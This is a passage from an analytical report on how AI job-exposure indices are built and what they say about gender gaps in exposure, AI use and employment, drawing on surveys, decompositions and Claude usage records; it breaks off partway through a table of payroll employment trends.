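IZA World of Labor and the Financial Times both recommend using several models, and averaging their ratings helps. In the British study, the nine models' ratings of a given activity and occupation had a standard deviation of about 0.11. If their errors are independent, the average of the nine ratings has a standard error of about 0.04. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that the models share.

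Suppose all nine models overrate clerical tasks by 0.10, perhaps because their training data contained the same articles about AI replacing secretaries. Averaging their ratings wouldn't reduce the error, and neither would adding more models that share it. With the Kenan Institute's employment figures, the error would widen the gender gap by 0.010. The same error in jobs that employ the same share of women as of men wouldn't affect the gap.

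The raters may share an error. The models' training data probably includes published studies of AI exposure, so later models may partly repeat what earlier ones concluded. Rai found that two leading measures mostly relabel cognitive work. Raters who all assume that desk work is exposed would agree closely even if they were wrong about particular desk jobs. Yin and colleagues call the approach circular because it uses the technology to measure its own reach.

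Human ratings provide only a partial check on those from language models. The British scores correlate at 0.76 with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings and at 0.75 with their GPT-4 ratings, so the agreement isn't limited to language models. But news about which jobs AI will change may also influence human raters, and the human annotators in 2023 were experienced reviewers of OpenAI's models.

The British researchers looked for signs that models had learned from reports of how people use AI. If they had, each new generation should rate tasks as more exposed, particularly those people already bring to chatbots. Scores generally didn't rise, and the average from Google's models fell from 0.40 to 0.29 over three versions. But in one of six comparisons between generations, ratings shifted towards the tasks people use Claude for. The newer model may have learned from reports of AI use, or it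 may be better at judging the tasks.

They also checked whether the ratings contain hidden assumptions about women's and men's work. After accounting for each worker's activities and broad occupation, they found almost no remaining relationship between exposure and sex. But this check can miss bias in how a whole occupation is rated. If a model underestimated the judgment and tact in secretarial work, it would do so for female and male secretaries alike, and adjusting for occupation would hide the error.

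### Checking the ratings against what people do

Only evidence from outside the models can reveal an error they share, and records of what people ask chatbots seem the obvious choice. Mouchel and colleagues tested how often a task with recorded Claude use had a higher exposure score than one without, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The figure was 77% for GPT-4's 2023 ratings across all tasks, and between 79% and 82% for different versions of the seven-model index.

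Much of that success comes from separating office tasks from physical ones. Among the tasks GPT-4 had rated as exposed, its scores were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The seven-model versions were right 64% to 67% of the time. The comparison between clerks and engineers depends on differences within this group, where the ratings are weakest.

Usage records have their own bias because they reflect who uses a particular chatbot. Yin and Ogut (2026) found in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 32% of conversations with the consumer version of Claude and 52% on the business side, but only 3.4% of American employment. Women hold 27% of the jobs in this group, according to the Kenan Institute. An index based on these records would tend to raise men's measured exposure, even if women's tasks were equally suited to AI.

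The estimates also depended on the source of the conversation records. Yin and Ogut kept the 2023 ratings and the statistical method fixed across ten sets of Claude and Microsoft Copilot records. The estimated relationship with employment varied by a factor of 1.9, and switching from Claude's consumer data to its business data reversed the sign in every case they could compare.

Ratings can also agree with usage partly because the usage measure itself depends on ratings. The Financial Times reported that GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, matched actual AI usage best. But Mouchel and colleagues point out that Anthropic's widely used measure of Claude use sets a task's usage to zero if GPT-4 rated the task as unexposed. If the comparison relied on that measure, it was biased in GPT-4's favor.

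Workers' own reports are another check. In the British survey, scores from the nine models predicted moderately well who said they used AI software at work. In pairs of one worker who reported using it and one who didn't, the user had the higher score about 72% of the time. The researchers warn that workers may be influenced by the same public discussion as the models. Someone who has heard that AI helps with solving problems may call any problem-solving software AI and overlook the AI in a grammar checker.

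A more direct test is to have workers judge the output, as in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which supplied the judgments that Sartor and colleagues compared with the AIOE. Language models attempted tasks based on O\*NET, and workers scored the results from 1 to 9. A score of 1 to 3 meant the output needed substantial or complete rework, a 7 meant it met the minimum requirements and could be used as delivered, and a 9 meant it was better than the average worker's. Sartor and colleagues report that the models' output was at least average human quality on about half of the tasks.

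These judgments are harder to dismiss as repeated opinion because the workers rated finished work. But they measure something different from the 2023 rubric. A draft that needs 15 minutes of corrections scores below 7, but it may still halve the time a letter takes. The workers also saw only tasks for which GPT-4 had rated a time saving of at least 10% as possible, so their ratings could show that GPT-4 had overrated a task but not that it had wrongly excluded one.

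Acceptance rates varied from about 50% to 69% across job families. That range is too narrow to remove the contrast between office and manual work, but it could reorder the desk jobs. The clerk and engineer from the invented economy at the start scored 0.60 and 0.45. If workers accepted 50% of the output on the clerk's tasks and 69% on the engineer's, multiplying each score by its acceptance rate would give 0.30 for the clerk and 0.31 for the engineer. If the rates were swapped, the scores would be 0.41 and 0.23, and the clerk's lead would be larger than before.

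## How much of the gap comes from men and women holding different jobs

If a study gives everyone in an occupation the same score, any gender gap it finds comes only from women and men holding different jobs (a composition effect), no matter who rates the tasks. A study can also measure gaps within occupations if it allows women and men in the same job to have different scores.

### Why the usual formula can give only one answer

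Suppose the women and the men in an occupation could have different scores. The gap would then have two parts:

**gap = Σ (w − m) × E + Σ [w × (W − E) − m × (M − E)]**

For each occupation, w and m are the shares of employed women and men who hold that job. E is the average exposure of everyone in the occupation, W is the average for women and M is the average for men. The first sum is the usual formula for the composition effect. The second measures differences in exposure between women and men in the same job. If a study gives each occupation one score, W and M both equal E, so every term in the second sum is zero, even if women and men in the same job do different work.

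The invented economy of clerks, engineers and cooks had a gap of zero. Suppose a researcher watches the clerks and finds that the women spend 37% of their time drafting letters and 13% receiving visitors, while the men spend 29% and 21%. Both spend the other half updating records. Female clerks then score 0.62 and male clerks 0.54. Suppose also that female engineers score 0.50 and male engineers 0.43. If the economy employs as many women as men, each occupation's average is the same as before.

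| Occupation | Single score | Women's score | Men's score | Gap from different jobs | Gap within the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.54 | +0.120 | +0.012 |
| Engineer | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.135 | +0.020 |
| Cook | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | +0.015 | 0.000 |
| Total | | | | 0.000 | +0.032 |

Women's average exposure is now 0.361 and men's is 0.329, so women are about 10% more exposed, but the usual calculation would still show no gap.

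A study with one score per occupation therefore assumes that occupational segregation explains the gap and can't test whether it does. Murugan and colleagues call women's concentration in white-collar and sales work "the dominant structural mechanism" behind the gap, but their method allows for no mechanism except the mix of jobs. Such a study can show how large the gap is and which jobs produce it. For example, Murugan and colleagues find that sales work matters a great deal for the differences between countries.

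Pay is a useful comparison because economists can see each worker's wage. The economist Aspasia Bizopoulou writes in LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, that women's choice of occupation accounts for at most 35% of the gender pay gap in nine European countries. Most of the gap is between women and men with the same job title. A study that gave everyone in an occupation the same wage would have attributed the whole gap to occupations.

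### An Austrian decomposition

Economists often split a gap between two groups with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca applied to wages in 1973. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate how the outcome varies with characteristics such as age and education, for women, for men and for everyone together.
2. For each characteristic, take the difference between women's and men's averages and multiply it by the characteristic's effect in the estimate for everyone. The sum of these products is the *explained* part of the gap.
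3. Call the rest *unexplained*. It covers characteristics that have different effects for women and men, and anything the researcher left out.

Rubanik's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Gender Gap in Exposure to GenAI*, applied the method to the ILO's exposure scores, using data on 21,489 workers from Austria's labour force survey for the first quarter of 2025. Women's average exposure was 0.32 and men's was 0.27. The decomposition uses logarithms, and the gap of 0.1616 on that scale converts to women being 17.5% more exposed.

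Working hours show how the second step goes. In the survey, 86.2% of men and 46.9% of women worked full-time, which means at least 36 hours a week. In the estimate for everyone, full-time workers' exposure was lower by 0.0245 on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying 0.393 by 0.0245 gives 0.0096, or about 6% of the gap. The same calculation for the other main characteristics, using Rubanik's estimates, gives these results:

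| Characteristic | Women | Men | Share of the gap it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works full-time | 47% | 86% | 6% |
| Education (share with a degree shown) | 24% | 19% | 5% |
| Average age group | 40–44 | 40–44 | about 0% |
| Years with current employer | 9.9 | 11.6 | −2% |
| Employer has 250 or more staff | 20% | 28% | −4% |

A negative figure means that the gap would be slightly wider if women matched men on that characteristic. All the characteristics together explain 5.3% of the gap.

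Rubanik nevertheless reports that education accounts for 72% of the gap. Only about five of those 72 percentage points come from women and men having different levels of education. Almost all the rest comes from the same level of education being associated with different exposure for women and men. Upper-secondary education, the highest level that nearly half of the workers reached, is associated with 34% higher exposure than compulsory schooling for women but only 11% for men. The likely reason is that this level, which includes apprenticeships, leads many men into trades and many women into offices, though the thesis doesn't break the figures down by occupation. A bachelor's degree is associated with a larger increase over compulsory schooling for men (60%) than for women (35%). The gap is therefore much wider among workers who stopped at upper-secondary level than among those with a bachelor's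 degree.

The thesis also names age as one of the strongest influences, one that narrows the gap, but the size of this effect depends on how the age groups are numbered. Rubanik numbered five-year groups from 1, for workers aged 15 to 19. The average worker is in group 6.1, and the effect of moving up a group differs between women and men by 0.0238. Multiplying the two gives 0.145, nearly as much as the whole gap. If the numbering had started from zero at ages 40 to 44, the average would have been 0.1 and the result about 0.002, with the difference moving into the unexplained constant. Regardless of the numbering, older women are less exposed than younger women with otherwise similar characteristics, by about 2% for each five years, while age makes no clear difference among men.

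An ILO score depends only on the occupation, so the unexplained part of the gap in scores can mean only that women and men of similar age, education and hours hold different jobs. Rubanik treats it as a sign of possible discrimination, as studies of pay often do. That reading fits pay studies better, because there the unexplained part can include women earning less than men for the same work. Rubanik left occupation out of the analysis because it fixes the score, and including it would have explained the whole gap. Discrimination may well be one reason women and men hold different jobs, but the decomposition can't separate it from the other reasons.

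The 17.5% figure for the Austrian gap is also less certain than it looks. As a check, Rubanik combined the ILO scores with Eurostat employment figures for 2024. The results are 0.32 for women and 0.28 for men in the main text, but 0.331 and 0.312 in the appendix, a gap of about 6%. The appendix also puts the average for all Austrian workers at 0.333, above both the women's and the men's figures, which is impossible if the three averages cover the same people. The breakdown by sex may therefore leave out some occupations. The survey is the better source because it matches a score to each worker.

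### Same title, different tasks

None of this tests the assumption that women and men with the same job title do the same work. Some of the clearest evidence against it comes from cancer research, where epidemiologists need to know which chemicals people handled at work and used to infer this from job titles. *Identifying gender differences in reported occupational information* (Locke, Colt and colleagues, 2014) pooled questionnaires from three American studies in which 1,360 women and 2,245 men described their past jobs. Among janitors, 79% of the women and 44% of the men polished furniture, while 50% of the women and 73% of the men stripped floors. Women who did degreasing in product manufacturing spent a median of 6.3 hours a week on it, compared with 3.0 for men. The researchers caution that women and men may also remember or report the same work differently.

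Men and women in the same office jobs also report doing different tasks. Bizopoulou's *Task Profiles and Gender Wage-Gaps Within Occupations* uses a 2011 OECD survey that asked 35,139 workers in nine European countries how often they did each of 39 tasks. Among executive secretaries, men did more problem solving and more work with people, such as negotiating and advising, and less typing than women. The sample included only 48 male and 198 female secretaries, so these details are uncertain. Women's and men's tasks differed most among shop sales assistants, accounting associate professionals and accounting clerks, and the last two do the kind of desk work that raters consider highly exposed. Bizopoulou's later *Job Tasks and Gender Wage Gaps within Occupations*, which covers thirteen countries, again found that women reported spending less time than men on certain tasks in the same occupations.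 Having children widened the difference but didn't fully account for it.

It is harder to say which way these differences would move the exposure gap. Female secretaries would score higher than male ones under the 2023 rubric, because a chatbot can halve the time it takes to type up a letter but not to negotiate in person. But male secretaries also spent more time reading manuals and solving complex problems. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, the models gave their highest ratings to writing long documents, reading them, keeping up to date and applying new knowledge, so the men might score higher on those ratings. Across all occupations, men gave more presentations, planned more and used spreadsheets more, and a chatbot can help with all three.

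Job adverts show how much the work under one job title can vary, but not who holds the jobs. O\*NET lists 13 tasks for economists. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) extracted 24,048 different tasks from 2,818 adverts for economists, and its exposure scores vary with the seniority and specialism of the post. If men hold more of the senior posts in an occupation, scoring each post separately would capture some of the difference between men's and women's exposure that a single score misses.

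### What workers' own reports find

The British index used in *Nine Raters, One Index* is one of the few that could detect a difference within occupations, because it scores each worker separately. The paper finds almost no overall gap between women and men. It also compares people within the same detailed occupational group, of which there are roughly 90. Within these groups, of the differences by sex, age, ethnicity and education, only the one between graduates and others is still distinguishable from zero, at 2.7 percentile points, down from about 25 before accounting for occupation.

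They publish no separate figures for women and men within occupations, but any difference was too small for their survey to detect. Since the overall gap was also close to zero, the composition effect must have been small. British women and men hold different jobs, but on this index the differences roughly cancel out, as they did in the invented economy.

Occupation also explains almost all of the recent rise in British workers' exposure. Their average exposure rank rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24, and 99.6% of the rise came from the growth of more exposed occupations. Workers' answers about which activities mattered hardly changed within occupations.

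This supports the usual assumption, but the test is weak. Two secretaries can differ on this index only in how important they say its broad activities are, so the index would probably miss much of the difference that Bizopoulou found among secretaries.

### How broad categories change the gap

A similar problem arises when researchers merge occupations. Murugan and colleagues used 40 broad groups, one of which combines lawyers with musicians. They scored each group by taking the simple average of its occupations' scores, so an occupation with a thousand workers counts as much as one with a million.

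In the following invented example, a researcher merges four occupations into two groups. The shares are percentages of all employed women and of all employed men.

| Group | Occupation | Exposure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | Payroll clerk | 0.70 | 9% | 2% |
| Clerks | Warehouse stock clerk | 0.40 | 1% | 8% |
| Health | Nurse | 0.25 | 9% | 1% |
| Health | Health data analyst | 0.65 | 1% | 3% |

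With separate scores, the two kinds of clerk add 0.021 to the gender gap. Merging them gives every clerk a score of 0.55, and since 10% of women and 10% of men are clerks, their contribution disappears. Merging the health jobs instead raises their contribution, from 0.007 to 0.027, because nurses and analysts both get a score of 0.45 and far more women than men work in the group. Weighting the group's average by the number of workers would lower this to 0.022, still about three times the contribution with separate scores.

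Merging therefore shrinks the gap when women hold the more exposed jobs within a group, and enlarges it when women are concentrated in the group's less exposed jobs. In this example the two errors almost cancel, so the total is 0.028 with the detailed scores and 0.027 with the merged ones. In a real economy, researchers can't tell whether the errors cancel without the detailed figures, and if they have those, they don't need to merge.

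Converting scores from one country's classification to another's averages them in the same way. Murugan and colleagues tested their results against American scores, which they converted through two versions of the American classification and then into ISCO. At each stage, one code could match several others, and they took a simple average of the matches. If an ISCO code matches two American occupations that score 0.90 and 0.30, it gets 0.60, even if nearly everyone with that code works in the first occupation.

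The conversion seems to distort the overall ranking very little. The converted scores of Eloundou and colleagues had a correlation of 0.954 with the ILO's across the 40 groups, and a more careful treatment of multiple matches raised it only to 0.957. But the two sets of scores differed most for a few occupations, including computing professionals, most of whom are men in many countries. Murugan and colleagues report this comparison for each country's overall exposure but not for its gender gap, which depends much more on individual occupations dominated by one sex.

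### Why women and men hold different jobs

Exposure scores don't explain why men and women hold different jobs. In *When AI Met Gender* (King's College London, October 2026), Seo and Chung attribute the difference partly to unpaid care. Women do more of it, which leaves them less time to retrain, and Seo and Chung argue that unpaid care also lowers the value people put on similar paid work. Women also hold more of the part-time, fixed-term, low-paid and gig jobs that employers cut first. The report supports these explanations with a theoretical framework and earlier research, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributes.

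The Austrian survey gives the care explanation only weak support. Rubanik tested whether workers who live with only a partner and children have different exposure. Exposure was about 2% lower for men in these households, with no clear difference for women. Household type accounted for 7% of the gap. But a mother may have chosen a job with short hours years earlier and stayed in it after her children left, and a question about her present household would not capture this.

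Seo and Chung also suggest that a society's values influence which work people consider automatable, and that people too readily consider jobs replaceable when they see them as "supporting" others. If raters see secretaries this way, part of the gender gap in scores reflects their opinion of the work, and averaging the scores of several raters wouldn't remove it.

Their report also says the ILO predicts that female-dominated jobs are twice as likely to be "replaced". The ILO's brief found them almost twice as likely to be *exposed*, as the law firm Lewis Silkin correctly says in its summary, *Gen AI occupational segregation and gender equality in the world of work* (2026).

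### Where women farm

In countries where women are more likely than men to farm, occupational segregation makes women's average exposure lower than men's, because farm work has some of the lowest scores on the ILO's index. Agriculture employs 0.4% of workers in the United States, 35% in India and 73% in Mozambique. Burundi, where subsistence farming dominates, has the lowest average exposure (0.144) of the 141 countries that Murugan and colleagues compared.

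Suppose farm work has an exposure score of 0.12 and all other work averages 0.30. If 60% of employed women and 40% of employed men farm, women average 0.192 and men 0.228. The gap, women minus men, is −0.036, close to Pakistan's. If the share of women in farming then fell to 20% while men's share stayed the same, the gap would become +0.036 without any change in what AI can do. Economic development could therefore turn a negative gap positive by moving women into shops and offices, a change many people would count as progress.

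Farming can't explain every negative gap. In Rubanik's comparison of 30 countries, most of them in the European Union, men were slightly more exposed than women in Norway, Luxembourg, Malta and Finland, where few people of either sex farm. These gaps are small, from −0.005 in Finland to −0.016 in Norway, and come from the same appendix as the doubtful Austrian average. They could result from missing occupations or from men holding a large share of highly exposed professional jobs.

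## Whether women in exposed jobs use AI as much as men

Exposure to AI mostly leads to gains or losses through use. A payroll clerk who never opens a chatbot gets no faster at payroll, however high the job's exposure score, and AI can't take over any of the clerk's work until somebody, possibly the employer, uses it. The exceptions are indirect effects. For example, an employer might hire fewer clerks because it expects AI to do the work later. Most exposure scores are the same for women and men in the same occupation, so they can't show whether both use AI equally, but surveys of workers can.

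### A survey of 35 European countries

The most detailed comparison is *From Exposure to Adoption*, by Golo Henseke of University College London. It uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, in which interviewers spoke in person with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of that year. They asked whether people used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT and similar tools as examples. Twelve percent said yes, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

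Henseke gave each worker the exposure score of their broad occupational group, based on language models' ratings under a version of the 2023 rubric. Only 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Workers whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were 10.1 percentage points more likely to use AI than others of the same sex, age and country. This difference fell to 6.6 points after controlling for education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 after also controlling for employer type and industry. Part of the relationship arises because workers in exposed jobs tend to be graduates who use computers, but exposure still strongly predicted AI use.

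Men used AI more than women (13.8% compared with 9.7%). To find out why, Henseke added possible explanations step by step, using data from the 33,228 workers with complete answers.

| What the comparison holds constant | Men's lead in use |
|---|---|
| Age, country, whether born abroad | 4.3 points |
| Also education and seniority | 5.6 points |
| Also occupation, computer use and type of task | 4.4 points |
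| Also employment status, part-time work, industry and workplace size | 4.0 points |

Adjusting for education widens the gap between men's and women's use of AI, because the women in the survey had qualifications and experience that usually go with more use. The other adjustments bring the gap back to about its original size. Differences in occupation therefore don't explain why men used AI more.

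The gender gap in AI use also depends on exposure. In the least exposed fifth of jobs, men and women used AI about equally. In the most exposed fifth, men were 7.5 points more likely to use it than women in the same occupational group. That is the largest gap in points, partly because few people in the other jobs used AI, and men can't be 7.5 points ahead where only 1.5% of workers use a tool. If the top fifth had equal numbers of men and women, roughly 29% of the men and 21% of the women would be using AI, making women about a quarter less likely to use it. Across all jobs, they were 30% less likely. In relative terms, women in exposed jobs were probably no further behind men than other women were, though the gap meant that more of them missed any benefits of using AI.

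Henseke's comparison within occupations also used broad groups, so some of the gap could come from women and men doing different jobs within a group. A Danish study that Henseke cites makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Across 11 exposed occupations, it found women 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work, even when it compared colleagues in the same workplace with a similar mix of tasks. The OECD brief cites a gap of 20 percentage points within occupations, apparently from an earlier version of the same research.

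Computing professionals and technicians score highest on Henseke's index, followed by legal, social and cultural professionals, while clerks score highest on the ILO's. The European result may therefore describe women in the professions better than it describes secretaries.

It is less clear that the women who didn't use AI had lost anything by 2024. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than non-users to report that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to report new tasks. But when Henseke used differences between countries and occupations to estimate AI's causal effect, he found no clear effect on either. People whose jobs were already changing may have been quicker to take up AI.

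### How far the gap has closed since 2024

Early research consistently found that men used generative AI more than women. Goldman and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 studies that put women about 25% behind men in using it. They also cite research on the first names of ChatGPT's users, in which the share of typically female names rose from 42% in data for 2022 to 2024 to slightly more than half by July 2025.

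The gender gap in overall AI use had nearly closed in the United States by February 2026. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), part of its report *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 50% of men and 47% of women used chatbots, and described them as equally likely to do so. In 2024 the figures were 39% and 28%. Pew asked a slightly different question that year, and only of people who had heard of chatbots, but those differences probably don't explain why the gap shrank from 11 points to three.

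Other figures from the same survey of 5,119 adults show larger differences.

| Share who use chatbots | Men | Women | Women's share ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all | 50% | 47% | 0.94 |
| Every day | 27% | 20% | 0.74 |
| For tasks at work (employed people only) | 40% | 35% | 0.88 |
| ChatGPT | 44% | 44% | 1.00 |
| Copilot | 22% | 13% | 0.59 |
| Claude | 9% | 4% | 0.44 |

Use at work matters most for jobs, and ChatGPT's user records are poor evidence of it because more than 70% of messages are unrelated to work. Pew's five-percentage-point gap among employed people is better evidence. By that measure, women are about 12% less likely than men to use chatbots at work, roughly half the shortfall in the earlier review.

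But Pew didn't compare women and men in similar jobs. If women's jobs are more exposed, and women and men in equally exposed jobs use AI at the same rate, a larger share of women than men should be using it at work. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people in highly exposed jobs used chatbots at work and 20% of everyone else did. The IMF researchers put 68% of American women and 51% of men in highly exposed jobs, so about 47% of women and 40% of men would be using them. The actual figure for women is 35%. With these made-up rates, women would be about 12 points behind men in similar jobs, rather than five. If women and men are equally exposed, as the OECD found, the five-point gap doesn't need this adjustment.

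The gap is nevertheless narrowing. Henseke cites a study by Bick and colleagues that found much smaller differences between women and men in Europe and the United States by late 2025. He suggests that women may have adopted AI later than men without falling behind permanently. Use has also grown quickly, and *From Exposure to Adoption* reports a rise among American workers from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. A Gallup poll of 23,717 employees that February found that half used AI in their jobs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026), though that figure covers all kinds of AI and isn't broken down by sex. The European pattern dates from 2024, when 12% used AI, so it describes early adopters of a tool that is now common.

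### Why women might hold back

One explanation for women's lower use of AI is that they worry more about its effects on society. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, tested this with a British government survey that questioned 4,225 adults in 2023 and another 4,947 in 2024. They found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women were frequent users of generative AI for personal purposes, meaning they used it at least once a week.

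The gender gap in AI use was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health and the environment. Among young, digitally confident people with many such worries, it exceeded 45 points. Stephany and Duszynski also trained separate statistical models to predict AI use among women and men. A combined measure of concern about society was among the best predictors of women's use but was less useful for predicting men's.

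The survey didn't follow the same people over time, so the researchers matched respondents from 2023 with similar ones from 2024. Greater optimism about AI's effect on society went with a larger rise in use among women, which narrowed the gap. This is consistent with worry keeping women away, but using a chatbot and finding it harmless may also reduce worry. The overall gap is only 5.4 points, so the 45-point gap must come from a small group, and figures from small groups are erratic. The headline comparison is also about personal use, but a clerk whose employer builds AI into the payroll system has less choice about using it.

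The jobs women hold don't seem to fully explain their greater caution about AI. Fortune (2026) reports research in which women saw AI as riskier than men did, both in jobs AI was likely to support and in jobs at risk of automation. Stephany and Duszynski argue that such caution may be a reasonable response to real harms, so encouraging women to use AI more would be the wrong remedy by itself.

Conditions at work may matter as much. A survey by Lean In, an American organisation that campaigns for women at work, found that managers had encouraged 37% of men but 30% of women to use AI. Among people who had used it in their jobs, 23% of men and 18% of women had been praised for it. Goldman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged identical computer code. When they believed that the programmer had used AI, they marked down a woman's competence more than twice as much as a man's.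 A woman who expects that reaction has a good reason to avoid AI, or to use it without saying so. Surveys can't detect unreported use, so they may overstate the gap between men and women.

In the Danish research, women who hadn't used ChatGPT were more likely to say they needed training or were unsure how useful it would be, while men more often blamed restrictions set by their employer. Employers can address all of these barriers, which makes it more plausible that the gap will keep shrinking.

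### Anthropic's observed exposure

Records of what people ask a chatbot are an alternative to surveys. Anthropic built a score called *observed exposure* by combining Claude usage from August and November 2025 with the 2023 task ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, describe it as a measure of displacement risk.

Mouchel and colleagues give the formula for each task:

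**task score = enough use (1 or 0) × rated feasible (1 or 0) × automation weight (0.5 to 1)**

"Enough use" means at least 100 work-related observations, about 0.0025% of the traffic. A task passes the feasibility filter if GPT-4 rated its exposure as direct or integration-dependent in the 2023 ratings. The automation weight is 1 if Claude does the whole task, 0.5 if it only helps a person, and in between for a mixture of the two. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time each task takes.

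The invented clerk from the first section spends 35% of the time drafting letters, 50% updating the firm's records and 15% receiving visitors, and scores 0.60 on the 2023 rubric. Suppose that Claude's usage records contain plenty of letters, mostly with a person making changes, so that task has a weight of 0.6. They contain fewer than 100 examples of updating records and none of receiving visitors, so only the letters count. The clerk's observed exposure is then 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21.

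Now suppose companies start updating their records with automated software built on Claude. That task then gets the full weight of 1, and the clerk's score rises to 0.71. This is higher than the original 0.60 because the rubric counts a task that depends on additional software as only half exposed, but the task can count in full once people use Claude for it.

Most scores based on actual use are far below the 2023 ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that AI could speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but records of Claude use covered only 33% of them. The most exposed occupations were computer programmers (75%), customer service representatives (70%) and data entry keyers (67%), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had jobs that scored zero.

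A score of zero is hard to interpret. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched scored above zero, and they point out that a lawyer may use a specialist legal service that Anthropic's records don't cover. Massenkoff and McCrory say a language model could speed up authorising prescription refills, for example, but they never saw Claude do it.

Observed exposure can't show whether women use AI as much as men, because it gives everyone in an occupation the same score. Customer service representatives score highly largely because companies have built Claude into their own software. A woman in that job who has never used Claude gets the same score as a male colleague who uses it all day. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked information about Claude's effects outside people's sessions with it, and gave initial findings from a survey launched in April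 to help fill that gap.

### What the 16 percentage points measure

Massenkoff and McCrory found that the most exposed workers were "16 percentage points more likely to be female". Fortune (2026) repeated the figure correctly but illustrated the group with a lawyer, a financial analyst and a software developer. Readers could easily misread the figure to mean that women are 16 points more likely than men to have a highly exposed job.

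The original compares the most exposed quarter of American workers in August to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, to the 30% with no observed exposure. Women's share of the most exposed group was 16 percentage points higher. The comparison leaves out the 45% of workers in between.

Suppose, for illustration, that women are 47% of all workers, 56% of the most exposed quarter and 40% of the unexposed group. Then 30% of working women and 21% of working men are in the most exposed quarter, a gap of nine points rather than the 16 points between 56% and 40%. The figure supports the view that women's jobs are more exposed, but the gap is smaller than it sounds. The figure also combines data on the jobs women held in 2022 with data on how people used Claude in 2025.

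In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) also found that women tend to work in more exposed occupations. Their analysis builds on earlier work by Anthropic and Pew, so it isn't fully independent of either.

### How a chatbot's users affect the scores

Yin and Ogut measure how far a chatbot's users differ from the workforce by dividing each occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment. The ratio is about 9 for computing and mathematical jobs on the consumer version of Claude. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs, a ratio of 0.08.

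Anthropic's threshold turns such differences into differences in exposure. Suppose two tasks suit AI equally well, and each would produce 50 observations if Claude's users mirrored the workforce. The first task, with a ratio of 9, produces 450 and counts as exposed, while the second, with a ratio of 0.08, produces four and scores zero.

The effect on the gender gap is harder to work out. Heavy use by programmers raises men's average exposure, but office and administrative jobs, where most workers are women, also produce more than their share of conversations.

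Yin and Ogut tried to correct the scores by dividing each one by its occupation's ratio. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers then replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking, with office clerks rising 132 places. Most office clerks are women, so this suggests that the corrected scores would show a wider gender gap. But in their analysis of broad occupational groups, office and administrative support was among the groups whose exposure fell most, along with computing and sales. These results suggest opposite effects on the gender gap, which Yin and Ogut don't calculate.

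The correction may also go too far. Dividing by the ratio raises the scores of occupations that employ many people and produce few conversations, which may be why cashiers rank near the top. According to Mouchel and colleagues, the formula gives a task with 10,000 observations no more credit for use than one with 100. Heavy use by programmers therefore inflates their score only by pushing more of their tasks over the threshold or by changing the automation weight. Dividing their whole score by 9 would remove much more than this inflation.

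Another bias is that Claude's American users are mostly men, which probably lowers the scores of jobs held mostly by women. In Pew's survey, 9% of men and 4% of women used Claude, so women were about three in ten of its users, while ChatGPT's users were evenly split. If a secretary uses ChatGPT for letters and a male engineer uses Claude for reports, Anthropic's records contain only the reports. However, companies' automated use of Claude for customer service and data entry pushes the scores of jobs held mostly by women up.

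Scores also change as a chatbot attracts new users. In the 14 months between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute much of the movement to changes in who was using Claude, such as programmers joining after its coding tool launched. The records they tested, including those from Microsoft's Copilot, had rank correlations of at most 0.41 with workers' own reports of using AI in their jobs.

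The choice of records can reverse a result about women. Yin and Ogut estimated how women's employment changed in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. The relationship was positive when they measured exposure with Claude's business records, and negative with the other four measures they compared.

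## Whether women in exposed jobs have lost employment

Two American analyses from 2026 compare how women's and men's employment has changed in exposed jobs. Economists using payroll records found that young women had fallen behind young men in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, which suggests that AI isn't the main reason women trail men. Pew Research Center, using a household survey of workers of all ages, found that women fell further behind men as exposure rose, which seems to suggest that AI might be the main reason.

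### Young women on American payrolls

Economists at Stanford University analyse anonymised records from the payroll company ADP and report the trends each month in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*. When the dashboard launched, its sample covered 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The lab sorts more than 730 occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, using GPT-4's 2023 ratings of their exposure. Each group has the same number of occupations, but the most exposed group holds 38% of the workers and the least exposed holds 6%.

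In July 2026 the lab published separate results for women and men. Among workers aged 22 to 25, 43.8% of women and 32.4% of men were in the most exposed group. Employment in that group fell for both sexes, but faster for women.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Women | Men | Women behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed group, per year since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 points |
| Least exposed group, per year since November 2022 | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 points |
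| Most exposed group, past year only | −5.4% | −3.1% | 2.3 points |
| Least exposed group, past year only | −3.6% | +1.1% | 4.7 points |

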